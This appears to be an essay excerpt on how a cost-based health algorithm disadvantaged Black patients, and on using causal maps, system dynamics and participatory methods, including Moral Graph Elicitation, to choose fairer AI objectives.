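Many health systems in the United States run programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to help decide who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that one widely used algorithm gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients.

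Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

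To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real algorithm would probably raise the share by less, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm has to predict.

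The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have made the share 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only the quantity each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients to whom each algorithm gave the highest scores:

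| Quantity predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients then accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. A health system that mainly wants to find expensive patients would still predict total costs, while one that wants to reach the sickest would predict illness. This choice depends on values, but nobody could make it knowingly while believing that both targets would select much the same people.

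The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess to 7,758.

### The causal map behind the mistake

Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, trace the error to two causal beliefs. The first was that extra care for high-risk patients would lower total costs. The second was that sicker patients, whatever their background, had spent more on health care, and that nothing else affected their spending. A causal map of the second belief would have a single arrow from illness to cost.

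A fuller map would run from illness to the need for care, then to the care a patient receives, and then to cost. Factors that make care easier or harder to get, such as transport, time off work, childcare, trust in doctors and how doctors treat the patient, would also have arrows to the care received. Poverty and racial discrimination would have arrows to several of these factors. The map would show that two equally ill patients may cost different amounts because one finds care harder to get, so cost is a fair measure of illness only if both find it equally easy.

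Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence for some of these arrows. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor were significantly more likely to take up recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, use the same case to argue that developers should work out how access to care affects costs even if they have no data on access. They also point out that data alone generally can't identify the right causal map, because different maps can produce the same data. A developer who looked only at spending could have explained Black patients' lower costs by better health as easily as by poorer access to care.

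The map also needs an arrow from the programme to patients' health. Health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. None of the three targets tests this causal belief, though even the algorithm that predicted illness relied on it. Better coordination might do little for a patient with six advanced illnesses but keep a patient with three out of hospital.

People can also draw different causal maps of the same data. Lam's *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* sets out several for decisions such as lending. In each, race may affect something the lender can't observe directly, such as creditworthiness, which affects the data and so the decision. People who think the data are unbiased will consider it fair to leave race out of the algorithm, but those who think past discrimination has affected the data will expect an algorithm without race to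 carry that discrimination forward.

Lam attributes these beliefs to the political right and left based on theory, without asking people what they think. The maps also mark a variable as "biased" if a person blames outside forces for the differences between groups. Like "hostile", "biased" combines a description with a value judgment. A developer who wanted to separate beliefs from values would first ask people to draw the arrows, then ask which ones are unfair.

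### Turning a map into a simulation

So far the map runs only from illness to cost, but the algorithm's decisions also affect later data. Patients who miss out on the programme may keep receiving little care, cost little and get a low score again the next year. Alternatively, their untreated illnesses may lead to emergency treatment, which raises their costs and eventually their scores. They would then get help only after becoming much sicker. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had lower costs for specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis than equally ill White patients, so both effects may be occurring.

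System dynamics is a method for working out how such loops behave over time. Participants usually start with a causal loop diagram, which is a causal map with a sign on each arrow. A plus sign means the two variables rise and fall together, other things being equal, and a minus sign means one falls when the other rises. In Martin and colleagues' lending example, payments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher score brings the group more loans and so more borrowers. More borrowers make more payments, which raise the score further, so this is a reinforcing loop. But more borrowers also means more defaults, which lower the score and reduce lending, so this second loop is a balancing loop.

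The diagram doesn't show which loop will win. To find out, the group has to identify the stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and the flows that add to them or drain them. The number of borrowers is a stock:

borrowers next year = borrowers this year + new loans − loans paid off − defaults

Once the group has a rule for each flow, a computer can run the model year by year. The group also has to decide what to include in the model. Martin and colleagues' diagram assumes that people who default leave the system and have no further effect on it. A borrower who has defaulted might disagree, perhaps because relatives took over the debt and then missed their own payments.

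An invented version of the forum shows what a simulation can add. Users write 100 angry posts a day, and the platform begins to demote half of all angry posts, so that almost nobody sees them. Some authors resent this, and each resentful user writes one extra angry post a day until they calm down. Each week, the number of resentful users changes as follows:

resentful users next week = resentful users now + 0.4 × posts demoted per day − 0.3 × resentful users now

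The platform demotes half of the extra posts too, which creates more resentment and so more posts. The table compares this reinforcing loop with a simpler model, in which demoting the extra posts causes no further resentment:

| Weeks after demotion begins | Visible angry posts per day, with the loop | Visible angry posts per day, without the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 84 | 75 |
| 7 | 102 | 81 |
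| 12 | 122 | 83 |
| Eventually | 150 | 83 |

Without the loop, demotion permanently reduces visible angry posts from 100 to 83, but with the loop, the forum is worse off from the seventh week. A four-week trial would seem to prove Ana right in either case, and the difference between 84 and 75 might be too small to notice. The platform should therefore run its trial for at least twelve weeks. A map without numbers would not show how long the trial needs to be.

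Few people could work this out in their heads. By the twelfth week, about 49 users a week are becoming resentful and 43 are calming down. If moderators reduced the 49 to 46, they might expect fewer resentful users, but the number would keep rising because more people would still be joining the group than leaving it. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* that people can't keep track of the feedback loops and delays in social problems, so everyone's theory of what causes them is incomplete.

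Patients and forum users, like engineers, may know a cause well from experience and still misjudge its effect when it combines with others. It therefore makes sense to ask them what causes what and to have a computer calculate the combined effects.

The model's predictions also depend on its numbers. If 40 per cent of resentful users calmed down each week instead of 30, demotion would eventually make no difference. Users are unlikely to know that percentage, so the platform would have to measure it. The platform could also test the model by running it on an earlier period and comparing the output with what happened. A poor match would show that something was wrong or missing, though a good match wouldn't prove the model right, since other models might match equally well.

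### Who draws the map

Martin and colleagues propose that AI developers use community-based system dynamics, a form of the method that researchers have used with marginalised communities in public health, ecology and social work. They write that product managers, executives and business analysts now usually decide what problem an algorithm should solve informally, relying on their own experience. Under the proposal, these staff would work with policymakers and the people most likely to suffer from a mistake. For the health-care algorithm, those people would include Black patients.

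The participants would sketch the loops, define the stocks and flows, and use the simulation to test possible interventions. They would also learn to build and criticise models themselves, so they wouldn't depend on an expert to translate what they said. Their model would then guide what the algorithm predicts and which data to collect. In the health-care case, it might have led the developers to predict illness instead of cost and to collect data on missed appointments or travel times.

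The arrows in such a model record people's causal beliefs. Their values determine which stocks they want to raise or lower and what they consider fair. Martin and colleagues also want participants to help define fairness. A group that records only its finished model may lose track of who wanted what. It could keep causal beliefs and values separate by agreeing on the arrows first and then having each participant score the outcomes privately.

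Martin and colleagues think the health-care algorithm would probably have avoided its bias if African Americans with experience of the health system had taken part on equal terms. This is plausible, because someone who has struggled to get time off for an appointment knows that low spending doesn't always mean good health. But Martin and colleagues report no trial of the method in machine learning. The missing fact was also available elsewhere. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less spending for the same level of need. A health economist could also have pointed this out if asked what affects cost besides illness.

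The people who know about a problem may also have no power to change the objective. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations present weak or token consultation as participation, or use it to support decisions they have already made. They trace the concern to Arnstein, who argued that participation without a redistribution of power lets those in charge claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit. For example, a company could hold a workshop where patients draw a causal map, then continue to use a system that predicts cost.

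Publishing the patients' map would make it harder for the company to hide what it left out. If the map had an arrow from transport to care received and the company's final model didn't, outsiders could ask why. A company that had collected only ratings of the algorithm would have nothing comparable to publish. But a published map doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, and patients who expect the company to ignore them have little reason to take part.

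### Evidence on group model building

Martin and colleagues tested nothing themselves, but system dynamics researchers have spent decades studying group model building, the wider practice of making such models with clients or stakeholders. In *Group model building effectiveness*, Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom (2002) identified 107 published cases. In an earlier version of the review, Rouwette and colleagues noted that there were no standard protocols and that assessment methods differed between studies. The results are therefore hard to combine, since success in one case may not mean the same as success in another.

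Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987. Some were controlled experiments, and others measured the same people before and after the sessions. Before-and-after studies are weak evidence that the modelling itself helps, because people who spend a day discussing a problem with colleagues may understand each other better even without drawing a model. Scott and colleagues recommend studying several cases at a time, working in applied settings, and supplementing surveys with more objective measures.

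The reliance on surveys is the most serious of these weaknesses for setting an AI objective. Participants can report that they learned a lot, reached agreement and feel committed to the result even when their model is wrong. A developer needs to know whether the group's model predicts outcomes better than the model the developer would otherwise have used.

*Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* warns that field studies may mistake the effects of circumstances for effects of group model building, since an organisation that hires modellers may already be ready to change. It therefore describes a controlled experiment that compared the perceptions of 13 groups that used the method with those of 13 groups that did not. An experiment of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average group that uses the method scores higher than about 87 per cent of groups that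 don't, so it could miss a smaller benefit that was still well worth having.

### Collecting values without forecasts

Other participatory methods collect people's values in detail but don't ask for a causal map. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe Moral Graph Elicitation, which they tried with 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave and do his homework, and a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

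A second chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, then interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. If the participant offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule was meant to make possible, or ask about a time when the participant had made a similar choice. It turned the participant's replies into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when making such a choice. Ninety-seven per cent of participants got a card.

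Klingefjord and colleagues define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want a place that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the wish for intimacy counts as a value. The chatbot was instructed to check that the criteria on each card weren't merely instrumental, much as Woodward-Clyde's planning committee asked why it wanted offices abroad.

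To combine the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. Each arrow means "is less wise than", so the graph doesn't show what causes what, although it looks like a causal map.

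The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method that gives a vote more weight if it favours a value over another that already ranks highly. One result suggests that this can bring out the values of people with relevant experience. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, the participant had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

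About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. But they gave these ratings before seeing how a chatbot trained on the graph would behave, and Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet finished training one. GPT-4's stories may also have influenced the votes on wisdom, since its instructions were to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

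Moral Graph Elicitation thus removes means from people's answers, which should stop a system from treating them as ends, but it has nowhere to record people's beliefs about how those means lead to the ends. Suppose a parent first recommends strict limits on computer time, and the interview establishes that they want their son to become independent. The card will mention independence but not the parent's belief that limits lead to it, or any experience behind that belief, so the chatbot has to rely on its own assumptions about what works.

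The cards still contain some causal beliefs. One criterion was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience who could give her perspective. Whether older people would give her perspective or put pressure on her is partly a question of fact. If evidence showed that they usually put pressure on her, the participant who wrote the card might want to change it, but the moral graph has no way to connect the evidence with the card.

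The same three researchers also contributed to a broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that preferences mix values with other signals, such as addiction, social pressure and passing fads, and that they leave out people's reasons. It calls for "thick models of value" that would include those reasons, though it describes the work as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Two of its examples are someone who values honesty because it enables trust and someone who puts health first to be there for their children. Both reasons contain causal beliefs, so a thick model could include the beliefs that a moral graph leaves out, provided it marked them as claims that evidence could overturn.

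Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, worked more closely with fewer people. They asked 12 researchers who used language models in their work to keep a two-week diary of responses that didn't fit the situation. The participants noted what they had been trying to do and why, how the response differed from what they expected, and what they did about it. They then attended workshops of about three hours, where they discussed which of their values, such as research integrity or sustainability, had been at risk and designed ways for users to intervene.

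The diary records what the researcher expected the model to write, but not what they expected to happen if they used it. A researcher might object to an overconfident summary because it misrepresents the evidence, which they consider wrong in itself, or because they expect a reviewer to notice and reject their paper. Only the first objection would also apply to a private note. An extra diary question about what would have happened if the researcher had used the response unchanged could distinguish the two objections with little extra effort.

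### What a direct comparison would need

Obermeyer and colleagues came close to testing whether a better causal map produces a better objective. They trained new algorithms with the same data and method, changing only the target. Their results show that correcting one causal belief can make a large difference to whom a system helps. But the researchers chose the targets themselves, already knowing about unequal access to care, so the study doesn't show that asking patients would have led the developers to the correction.

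A health system could test whether building causal maps with patients helps developers choose a better target. It would give several teams of developers the same data and brief. Some teams would choose a target in their usual way, and others would first build a causal map with patients. A third group would spend the same amount of time talking to patients without drawing a map, to check whether the map adds something to the conversation. The health system would then train an algorithm on each team's target and compare how ill the selected patients turned out to be and, ideally, how much the programme helped them.

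The brief would have to state what the health system wants, for example to reach the sickest patients at a given cost. Otherwise a team might choose a different target because it had different values, and that difference would look like an effect of the map. The comparison should also use a problem whose hidden cause is not yet widely known. Most health care developers have probably now heard that cost is a poor measure of illness, so they might choose the right target without asking anyone.
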